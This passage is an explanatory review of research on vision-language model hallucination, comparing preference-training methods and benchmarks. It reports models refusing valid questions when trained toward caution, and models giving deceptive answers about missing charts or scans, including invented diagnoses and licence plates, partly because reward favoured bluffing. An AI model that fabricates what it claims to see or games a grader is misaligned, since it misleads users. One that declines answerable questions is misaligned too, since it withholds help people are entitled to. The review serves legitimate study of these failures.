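The image term also has a loophole, because training can satisfy it without teaching the model anything new about the full photograph. If training leaves the answer's log-probability at −42 with the full photograph and lowers it to −58 with the crop, the value inside $\sigma$ is again 0.8, but the model has only become less likely to give the answer from the crop.

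### How well mDPO works

Bunny's MMHal-Bench rating rose to 2.96 with mDPO, a gain too large to put down to chance. Its coverage on AMBER fell, however.

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO and mDPO on other models. The last column of the table gives the share of HallusionBench questions that a model answered correctly for every version of the image.

| Model | Training | Object HalBench, answers with an invention | AMBER, answers with an invention | AMBER, coverage | HallusionBench, every version right |
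|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 54.7% | 40.4% | 50.1% | 3.9% |
| | DPO | 58.1% | 34.5% | 55.5% | 7.1% |
| | mDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | None | 40.7% | 21.1% | 54.6% | 39.6% |
| | DPO | 38.5% | 20.5% | 54.9% | 39.8% |
| | mDPO | 39.2% | 20.8% | 54.7% | 39.7% |

For LLaVA-1.5, mDPO clearly reduced invented objects more than DPO did, and coverage stayed higher than before preference training. But mDPO did no better than DPO on HallusionBench, the most direct test here of whether a model uses the image, because the right answer often changes when the image does. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, neither method changed any score by more than about 2 points. mDPO's advantage may be limited to older models that had a lot of room to improve.

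### Covering up an expected object

A small random crop usually removes most of the scene along with the objects, so little is left that would lead the model to guess what is missing. A photograph of a dining room with no table is a harder test, because the rest of the room suggests one. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made such images by covering one object at a time.

Their program uses an object detector to find an object of one of COCO's 80 types, masks it, and repeats this until the detector no longer finds the object. The model being studied then describes the masked picture ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the hidden object, they keep the picture as one that reliably induces a hallucination. In one picture, a man serves cake to a group of children and the mask hides the table. LLaVA-1.5 described the children as gathered around a dining table, and added a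 cup and a handbag.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from about 800 pictures that had fooled every model they tried, including LLaVA-1.5 and several Qwen models. One task is a direct question about whether the hidden object is visible, and the other is a request for a detailed description. The table shows how often each model wrongly reported the hidden object. SENTINEL, a 2025 method, applies DPO to pairs of single sentences instead of whole answers.

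| Model | Training | Says yes when asked | Names it in a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| | mDPO | 50.7% | 53.2% |
| | SENTINEL | 38.3% | 38.8% |
| | HII-DPO | 28.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 3.6% | 47.0% |
| | HII-DPO | 2.2% | 17.4% |

When asked, Qwen2.5-VL almost never answered that the hidden object was visible, yet it named the object in nearly half of its descriptions. Poor visual recognition can't explain this difference. The model could detect that the object wasn't visible when a question drew attention to it, but not while it was describing the scene.

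The HII-DPO training method also uses masked pictures, taken from a different photograph collection. The model describes a masked picture sentence by sentence, and the program looks for points where one continuation names only objects that the detector can find and another names one that it can't. These two sentences, which follow the same opening text, become the preference pair. The pairs are on-policy because the model wrote both sentences.

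Most of the improvement on standard tests seems to come from sentence pairs. On Object HalBench, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers with an invented object fell from 52.7% to 4.0%, but SENTINEL had already reduced it to 5.5%. The masked pictures made a clear difference only on the new benchmark, and only when the hidden object was one the model tended to invent. When the hidden object was chosen at random, the model still named it in 37.2% of descriptions, about the same as SENTINEL.

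Three things make the benchmark figures hard to interpret. First, the untrained models score badly partly because the researchers chose pictures on which those models had failed. Second, the right response is always to leave the object out, so a model that says less will do better. Yang and colleagues don't report AMBER's coverage measure, which would have helped to show whether the trained model simply names fewer objects. Third, a mask hides the object but leaves a visible patch. After training, LLaVA-1.5 described one picture as a tree trunk with "the surrounding area being black", which suggests that it was describing the mask. A person who saw children and a cake around a blank patch might also guess that there was a table.

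### Why image contrasts can make a model overcautious

Yang and colleagues also tried their masked pictures in an mDPO-style image term, with the original photograph as the good image and the masked one as the bad. Adding this term to SENTINEL gave the lowest hallucination rates in the paper. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the hidden object in 8.6% of descriptions, and 1.5% of its Object HalBench answers had an invented object. But its scores on four tests of general ability fell by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

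They attribute this to the image term penalizing true statements. Suppose the mask covers only the milk in the fridge. The sentence listing strawberries, carrots, milk, blueberries and yogurts is now wrong about one item and right about four, but the term lowers the probability of the whole sentence. After many such pairs, a model may learn to avoid detailed lists whenever part of the picture is unclear. They also suspect that this training reduces the background knowledge the model needs for ordinary questions.

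HII-DPO's own pairs avoid this problem. Both sentences describe the same masked picture, and the true one is the winner.

The paper doesn't measure answer length, so its suggestion that answers grew shorter is a conjecture. Other results are consistent with it. On LLaVA-NeXT, Zou and colleagues report AMBER coverage of 61.2% after DPO and 57.9% after mDPO. Yang and colleagues found a much larger drop when they tested mDPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model's accuracy on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images, fell from 58.2% to 47.3%. Re-Align, another method that contrasts images, lowered it to 48.0%.

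Image contrasts don't always reduce coverage. OPPO, a method proposed by Zou and colleagues, ranks three versions of each image: a degraded copy, the original, and one that enlarges the region relevant to the question. The good answer should become more likely at each step. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of AMBER answers with an invented object fell from 40.4% to 14.9% while coverage rose from 50.1% to 59.3%, so less complete answers can't explain the drop. But OPPO also adds two terms that act on the text alone, so the three-way ranking may not account for all of the improvement. On Qwen2.5-VL the effect was again much smaller, with the rate falling from 21.1% to 19.2%.

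### C²-DPO: does the model use a caption?

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, applied a similar idea to written context. Their preference pairs come with an accurate caption of the image in addition to the image itself. They measured how strongly a trained model prefers the good answer, using the value inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, first with the caption and then without it:

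$$\text{gain} = \Delta(\text{image, question, caption}) - \Delta(\text{image, question})$$

After DPO and two of its variants, this gain was close to zero for most pairs. Models with a larger gain also hallucinated less. Ko and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves models "context-blind".

The evidence doesn't establish that. The image is present throughout the experiment, so the results don't show whether the model uses it. A model that had already extracted everything it needed from the image would also gain nothing from a caption.

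Their method, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the usual loss. One rewards a larger gain, and the other applies DPO to the pair without its caption, so that the model can't raise the gain just by doing badly when the caption is missing. These are the rates of Object HalBench answers that contain an invented object.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 16.1% |
| DPO without captions | 27.4% | 6.0% |
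| DPO with captions | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| C²-DPO | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The large reductions in hallucination come before the new terms are added. The 36% reduction in the abstract is from 2.5% for DPO that already had the captions to 1.6% for C²-DPO, a difference of about three answers on 300 images. The paper also claims a 60% reduction in the mention-level rate, but a fall from 1.6% to 1.0% is a reduction of 37.5%.

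Accuracy on HallusionBench rose only from 46.9% to 47.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 51.1% to 52.1% for Qwen2-VL-2B. Cui and colleagues tested C²-DPO for *DreamRealm* and found an invented object in 16.7% of its Object HalBench answers, more than three times the rate reported in the C²-DPO paper.

### False suggestions in the question

A question can itself cause the model to mention an absent object, as the question about the motorcycle rider did. *When Prompts Override Vision* introduces HalluScope, a benchmark that tries to separate this effect from poor perception and from the model's tendency to associate certain objects with each other.

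HalluScope has four questions for each image. For a photograph of a baseball game, the first three are whether the image contains a baseball bat (present), a statue (absent and unrelated) and a baseball cap (absent but expected). The fourth is what logo appears on the batter's cap, and the correct answer is that there is no cap. The table gives the share of correct answers on 3,000 images, for objects drawn from COCO's labels.

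| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Expected absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |

The third and fourth questions concern the same absent object, so the drop between them is a fair measure of the false premise's effect. The drop ranges from 17 points for Qwen2.5-VL to 48 for LLaVA-1.5. The premise may not account for all of it, because the format also changes from yes-or-no to open-ended and a language model grades the answers to the fourth question. How much this matters in practice depends on how often people ask about objects that aren't in the image.

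In the paper's training method, HalluVL-DPO, the model writes the preferred answer using a correct hint about which objects are present and the rejected answer using a false hint. An outside language model scores how clearly the two answers differ, and one version of the method gives pairs with clear contrasts up to three times the weight. Training used 20,000 pairs about computer-generated images. The results below are for the unweighted version. CP-Bench is an earlier test whose questions have either true or false premises.

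| Model | Training | Present object | Expected absent object | False premise | CP-Bench, false premise | CP-Bench, true premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 94.9% | 58.5% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 100% |
| | HalluVL-DPO | 87.4% | 76.5% | 83.5% | 71.2% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 93.3% | 85.3% | 58.0% | 19.2% | 88.0% |
| | HalluVL-DPO | 93.4% | 83.3% | 80.4% | 63.4% | 75.3% |

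LLaVA-1.5 went from accepting almost every false premise on HalluScope to rejecting five out of six. The drawback is that, after training, both models failed on about a quarter of the CP-Bench questions about objects that were in the picture (last column), typically by denying that the object was there.

Averaging the two CP-Bench scores, as with POPE's present and absent objects, removes most of the effect of a model becoming more likely to deny any premise. LLaVA-1.5's average rose from 50% to 73% and Qwen2-VL's from 54% to 69%. Both models therefore got better at telling true premises from false ones, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

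Qwen2-VL did not improve on the direct question about expected objects. Its training seems to have taught it to challenge the question, using what it could already detect in the image. LLaVA-1.5 improved on the direct question, but its MM-Vet score fell from 38.0 to 34.5.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the versions of Qwen2.5-VL they were built from, on five tests of perception that included MMVP and MMHal-Bench. The reasoning models hallucinated more at both sizes tested, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The paper also analyzed attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes the next one, and linked longer reasoning to less attention to the image.

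Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, found the same pattern on 300 COCO photographs. Reasoning models gave much less of their attention to the image, and more to text, than Qwen2.5-VL did.

Some of this happens because a long chain of reasoning adds text tokens, which take a share of the attention away from the image. Attention is also an imperfect sign that a model is using the image. Zou and colleagues show a model misreading the bus number 727 although its attention was on the right part of the picture. When they enlarged the regions that models attended to, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA rose from 49.3% to 58.1%. They take this to mean that models perceive the evidence but don't rely on it. But enlarging small text also makes it easier to read, so the experiment doesn't rule out poor perception.

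The reasoning models had also received extra training that Qwen2.5-VL had not. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* attributes the higher hallucination rate to reasoning itself because the increase appears at both model sizes, but the extra training could produce the same pattern. A better test would vary reasoning length within one model.

A roughly similar comparison on a leading system found the opposite. Kelly and colleagues tested a finished model, Gemini 4 Carbon, and found that it did slightly better on vision questions with more reasoning effort. The training experiments with mDPO, HII-DPO, C²-DPO and HalluVL-DPO all used open models, most of them with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and there is no good reason to assume that the effects would be the same size in leading systems.

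### Training the reasoning along with the answer

Errors in the reasoning tend to carry over into the answer. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, most answers contained an invented object when the reasoning contained one, and almost none did when it didn't. So preference training for these models should improve the reasoning as well as the answers.

Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Matters*, using a method much like the one in *mDPO*. They first trained a reasoning model with OPA-DPO, treating the reasoning and the answer as one long response. They trained a second version on pairs of responses that had the same reasoning and differed only in their answers. The two versions had similar rates of invented objects on CHAIR, though the paper shows this only in a chart. Hallucinations remained more common in the reasoning than in the answers.

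In principle, DPO covers both parts. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probability of the reasoning $c$ and that of the answer $a$ given the reasoning:

$$\log \pi_\theta(c, a \mid I, x) = \log \pi_\theta(c \mid I, x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid I, x, c)$$

But the loss depends only on the total, so training can lower it mainly through the answer. Kong and colleagues found that the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew faster in the answers.

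As with Bunny, the comparison depends on how much the full training achieved. On Object HalBench, OPA-DPO lowered the hallucination rate for one model from 34.0% to 29.0% and raised it for another from 36.7% to 40.0%. These effects are small and mixed, so they are not difficult to match.

Their remedy, RC-DPO, adds a term that holds the good answer fixed and changes the reasoning that comes before it:

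$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RC}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid I, x, c_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid I, x, c_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_w \mid I, x, c_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w \mid I, x, c_l)}\right)\right]$$

This has the same form as mDPO's image term, with good and bad reasoning ($c_w$ and $c_l$) in place of the true and damaged images. To find good reasoning, the model explores many chains step by step, and a second model, Qwen3-VL, scores them for accuracy and logic. To make bad reasoning, a program deletes the 20% of words that, as measured by attention, draw most on the image.

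| Model | Object HalBench, before | After OPA-DPO | After RC-DPO | AMBER coverage, before | After RC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7% | 40.0% | 21.7% | 63.7% | 59.5% |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0% | 29.0% | 21.3% | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7% | 30.3% | 18.7% | 58.3% | 56.8% |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7% | 27.0% | 24.3% | – | – |

RC-DPO reduced invented objects for all four 7-billion-parameter models, and the first three reductions are much larger than chance would explain. Coverage fell by 1.5 to 4.2 points on the three models for which the paper reports it, so some of the improvement comes from the models saying less.

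It doesn't explain the POPE results for R1-Onevision, whose accuracy on the adversarial version rose from 76.5% to 84.8%. Combined with the F1 scores, these figures imply that false yes answers fell from 22% to 6% while the model still recognized about 75% of the objects that were present, so it did get better at telling present objects from absent ones. But R1-Onevision started unusually low, and the other three models improved by at most about a point on the same questions.

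It is less clear whether the new term taught the models to reason from the image. A model could learn to rely less on reasoning with a fifth of its words missing because the text is broken, without checking it against the image. Reward models trained on edited answers seem to have learned a similar shortcut. A stricter version would use bad reasoning that reads smoothly but describes the image wrongly. Kong and colleagues list subtle logical errors and conflicts with common sense among the kinds of bad reasoning to try next.

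## Questions asked with the image removed

Removing the image can test whether a model bases its answers on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a test on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. OpenAI deleted every image, so the honest response to each question was that the chart was missing. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers.

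OpenAI calls a response deceptive when it misrepresents what the model did or how it reasoned. A model that reports a value from a chart it never received implies that it looked at the chart.

### Rewarding the admission that a task can't be done

OpenAI attributes some of this behavior to reinforcement learning. If a grader can't distinguish a bluff from a real answer, a successful bluff gets a high reward. Suppose a four-option question gives 1 point for the right answer and nothing for any other response. A random guess scores 0.25 points on average, while "the chart is missing" scores zero, so training favors guessing.

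For GPT-5, OpenAI added tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting it. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as a missing network connection. Some required a web browser that OpenAI had disabled. In others, OpenAI had deleted something essential from the request, such as the image a question was about.

In OpenAI's tasks, the trainer knows the right response before the model writes anything, because the trainer removed the image. When a model learns from human preferences, by contrast, one answer in a pair is preferred even if both describe an imaginary chart. A grader still has to recognize whether the model admits the image is missing, but that is much easier than checking a paragraph against a photograph. Training with missing charts can only teach a model when to decline, not how to read charts.

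The missing-chart test also closely resembles the training. GPT-5 improved most on tests that did.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, deceptive answers | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools, deceptive answers | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks, deceptive answers | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, unanswerable questions declined | 44% | 53% |

Outside researchers created AbstentionBench, and the gain on it was only 9 points. OpenAI does not report how often GPT-5 declined to answer the chart questions when the chart was present.

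### The same test on later models

The low rate did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) gives results for the next two models.

| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing charts, strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing charts, lenient output format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Deception in real user traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

Some prompts require a strict format, such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized following the format over reporting that the image was missing. That fits the 35-point gap between its two scores but doesn't explain why the lenient score also rose by 20 points. The strict format made no difference for GPT-5.1, so a model can evidently break the format to report a missing chart.

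The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret. OpenAI described the measure in August as the share of deceptive responses and in December as whether the model attempts an answer, so the scoring may have changed along with the model.

The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimate deception in representative user conversations with GPT-5.4, which was released in March 2026. They do not report a score for questions about missing charts. On a set of health questions, the model asked for missing context much less often than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI lists this as a weakness when information may be absent.

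Anthropic runs a similar test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with absent attachments or unfilled placeholders, and 500 more that call for tools the model doesn't have. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing content on 93.8% of the first set and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.8%. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the missing material isn't always an image.

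### Phantom-0

*Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026), found much higher rates. The researchers wrote 200 open-ended questions about images and sent them to leading models with no image attached. This test, called Phantom-0, covers 20 categories, including X-rays, license plates, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. A model's mirage rate is the share of questions it answers as if it had seen the image.

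With the image removed, the models, including GPT-5, still answered as if they could see it more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a license plate number, Gemini 3 Pro answered BYR 3342, from Texas. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, it answered ninety-eight people. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a nonexistent microscope slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

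A University of Virginia lesson plan on the study lists rates of 90.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 81% for GPT-5.1. Each rate is based on 200 questions and has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so Claude's place between the other two is uncertain.

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to make a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and photograph of a mole, 200 times each, without supplying the images. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered it, including heart attacks and melanoma that would need urgent treatment. However, the prompts stated that one image was attached, which imitates a failed upload but also gives the model false evidence that an image exists.

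### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 scored 9% on one test, and models in the same family scored far higher on the other. The tests differ in several ways, and neither team ran both under the same settings.

OpenAI's 9% is for GPT-5 with reasoning, while the Stanford runs included versions of the GPT models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5 was also trained on requests with a missing image, and the chart test may resemble that training more closely than a question about a bird does.

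Prompt wording has a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model. An instruction to answer directly raised its rate on blank and wrong images from 45% to 90%. GPT-5.2's trouble with strict formats fits this pattern. The Stanford team also found that models acknowledged a missing image more often in their public chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces used for testing, but that adding "Number of attachments: 1" removed the difference.

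Subject matter is a weaker explanation. When the chart was missing, o3 still answered deceptively 87% of the time, even though chart questions often ask for an exact value, which might make the absence easier to notice.

The grading also differs. For Phantom-0, GPT-5 read each response and counted it as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response did not have to describe anything to be a mirage, so answering only "Spanish" when asked about a newspaper's language would count. Under OpenAI's August definition, a response counted only if a grader classified it as deceptive.

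The most likely explanation is that GPT-5's training worked well on requests like those it was trained on and carried over poorly to others. A low mirage rate on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

### How much accuracy survives without the image

A model will answer some questions correctly even without the image. Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them.

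That ratio includes correct guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 70% with the scans and guesses at random without them keeps 71% of its accuracy. The study gives enough detail on three multiple-choice benchmarks to correct for this. The last column below gives the ratio after both accuracies are reduced by the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on MMMU-Pro (four options) and 20% on the other two (five options).

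| Model | Benchmark | With images | Without | Share kept | Share kept above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1 | MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

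The corrected shares are well below 70% to 80%, but they are still large for tests of vision, and MMMU-Pro's makers had tried to remove the questions that text-only models could answer. The figures also contradict the study's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

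Models can get these questions right without images when a medical question describes the patient's symptoms, when one option is much more likely than the rest, or when the question has leaked into the training data. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests the model had some familiarity with the tests.

GPT-5.1 did worse when it was told that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. Asadi and colleagues take this as a sign that a model works differently when it behaves as though an image exists. However, the added instruction also asked for a written reason, so mentioning the missing image was not the only difference between the prompts.

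Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that a model may answer from patterns in the text or, by a separate process, form a false internal picture and answer from that. Rewriting the questions would help only with the text patterns. Their evidence is that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activations could often distinguish responses they had labeled as mirages from the rest. But they labeled a response a mirage if the model gave much the same answer with and without the image, so a model that looked at the image and confirmed the obvious answer would get the same label.

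The models can still use the images they receive. GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with images than without them. Simpler tests depend more on the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) found that without images, seven open models fell to nearly chance accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions and on two other tests.

Fine detail matters less on POPE than that result might suggest. Deleting a random three-quarters of the image tokens lowered two models' scores by only about 3% and two others' by even less. The vision encoder has already mixed information between the tokens, so the deleted ones are partly redundant. When Lan and colleagues used an image editor to replace the object a question asked about with something unrelated, models still said the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases.

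The models could also answer "unknown." With no image, six of the seven never did, and InternVL3-8B did 11% of the time. But when the image was mostly noise, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%. These two models could recognize that an image was useless, but they did not respond the same way when there was no image.

### A text-only model wins at chest X-rays

ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't accept images, and fine-tuned it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the X-rays removed. On the private test set, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable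 from the reference ones.

The comparison favored the small model, which had trained on questions from the same source. It had learned which answers tend to go with which questions on the test, something a radiologist has no reason to know. Its win shows that a model can reach the top of this benchmark without any ability to read an X-ray, so a high score there is not evidence of that ability. The result doesn't show that the larger models answer the same way.

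The same problem affects claims about preference training. CHAIR-DPO, for example, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, by one point. A gain like that could come from better use of the images or from better guessing. Testing the model without images before and after training would help separate the two. Suppose training raises accuracy from 60% to 66% with images and from 45% to 51% without them. The images add 15 points both before and after training, so the gain probably doesn't come from better use of them.

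Paired tests such as HallusionBench and MMVP are harder to pass from the question text alone, because a model that receives no image can't tell the two pictures in a pair apart.

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which filters an existing benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. It removed about three-quarters of the questions on three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, down from 61.5% on the full benchmark.

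GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing, and the filter is a likely reason. The filter keeps only questions that the model got wrong from the text, including those whose wording points to a wrong answer, and removes questions that the model could also have answered from the image. The score does not measure how well GPT-5.1 interprets images, and the study includes a warning against treating these scores as absolute.

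### Why the usual loss barely penalizes ignoring the image

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to supervised fine-tuning. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the correct answer. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the answer is on average. The best possible model that uses the image has a loss of $H(A \mid Q, V)$, and the best possible model that ignores it has a loss of $H(A \mid Q)$. The penalty for ignoring the image is the difference:

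$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much the image adds to what the question already gives away. Suppose the training data often asks whether there is milk in a fridge, the answer is yes 90% of the time, and the photograph always settles it. A model that looks can reach a loss of zero. A model that never looks and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of

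$$-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 = 0.325$$

If the answer is yes 99% of the time, the penalty shrinks to 0.056. If yes and no are equally common, it is 0.693.

The penalty is therefore small only when the question reveals the answer. Ahmed and colleagues studied ten subject areas, from X-rays to documents and video frames, and found that having the image raised accuracy by anywhere from 1 to 77 points, so the argument applies well to some areas and badly to others.

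Ordinary training data contains no blank or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't measure how a model responds to one. The researchers suggest that the model then answers as if it had been given the image most likely to accompany the question. People tend to photograph and scan noteworthy things, which could explain why Gemini's imaginary scans so often showed disease.

### TIDE: training on blank and wrong images

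Their method, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains only the layer that connects the vision encoder to the language model. It sees a question with five candidate images, or sets of images, and learns to match the question to the right one. If $s_0$ is the similarity between the question and the correct image, and $s_1$ to $s_4$ are the similarities for the wrong ones, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s_0/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s_k/0.2}}$$

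A model that scores all five images equally has a loss of $\log 5 = 1.61$, and the loss falls as the correct image's score rises relative to the others.

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 questions, each shown four times:

- With the correct image, the target is the correct answer.
- With an all-black image, the target is a statement that the image is blank.
- With a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray, the target is a statement that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
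- With an unrelated image, such as a street scene for an X-ray question, the target is the same statement.

All four count equally in the loss. As in GPT-5's training, what the researchers did to the image determines the right response, so nobody has to compare two answers. But TIDE gives the model a response to imitate, while OpenAI rewarded responses the model wrote itself.

Ahmed and colleagues applied the same recipe to ten open models, repeating it with different random seeds for three of them, for 15 training runs. They tested each on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models answered as if the image were valid for 45% to 88% of the blank and wrong images. After training, the range was 3% to 18%.

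The judge, GPT-5.5, read a caption of the image the model actually received. On 420 responses that people had also labeled, it caught 96% of the mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its flags. The true mirage rates are therefore probably lower than the measured ones, both before and after training.

The results varied greatly by type of image. These are the averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

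| Image | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage rate | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated | Mirage rate | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, but of the same kind | Mirage rate | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Training almost eliminated mirages on blank images. On wrong images of the same kind, the mirage rate fell by 13 points, but false abstention on correct images rose by 12. Most of that improvement could come from the model declining more often in general, much as a model can give fewer false "yes" answers on POPE by answering "no" more often. People also found the wrong images hard. Two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140, compared with 13 of 140 blank images.

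### The price in false abstention

Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in random seed, false abstention on correct images ranged from 3.5% to 25%. The runs with the lowest mirage rates declined valid questions most often. The trade-off was larger for InternVL3-8B. A second run lowered its mirage rate from 13.5% to 2.9%, but false abstention rose from 6.2% to 44.3% and accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35.9%.

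Much of the variation in mirage rates seems to come from how readily a model declines to answer, which researchers can adjust after training. In one run, making the first word of a refusal less probable cut false abstention (declining valid questions) from 29% to 10%, but raised the mirage rate from about 6% to 10%. When two runs were adjusted to have equal false abstention rates, their mirage rates differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 before. A mirage rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false abstention rate.

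### Which part of the training mattered

The researchers retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different parts of the second-stage data, skipping the first stage. Mirage rates here cover blank and wrong images together.

| Training examples | Mirage rate | False abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Correct and blank images | 61.1% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
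| All four kinds | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |
| Correct images, with some unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on correct images raised accuracy by 7 points but more than doubled the mirage rate, a problem that measuring accuracy alone would have missed. Adding blank images taught the model to decline only blank images, and its mirage rate on both kinds of wrong image was 91.6%. Teaching it to decline unanswerable questions about valid images did not help either. The model needed training on the particular kind of failure, which is consistent with GPT-5's uneven results.

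The table also suggests that the second stage accounts for most of the reduction in mirages, since the first stage alone raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. The mathematical case for the first stage is also weak, because the proof that a model ignoring the image can't be optimal concerns a different loss. When the researchers trained with that loss, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

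Other methods reach similar mirage rates without retraining the model. A prompt telling Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline when necessary lowered its mirage rate to 7.0%, with a false abstention rate of 38.0%. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate image-text model to check whether the picture fits the question, and withholds the answer if it doesn't. Across 14 models, this detector lowered the mirage rate from 57–75% to 7.5%. Ahmed and colleagues found that a detector of this type could match TIDE's mirage rate on Qwen2.5-VL-7B at a similar rate of false abstention, but the trained model answered more valid questions correctly (45% against 38%).

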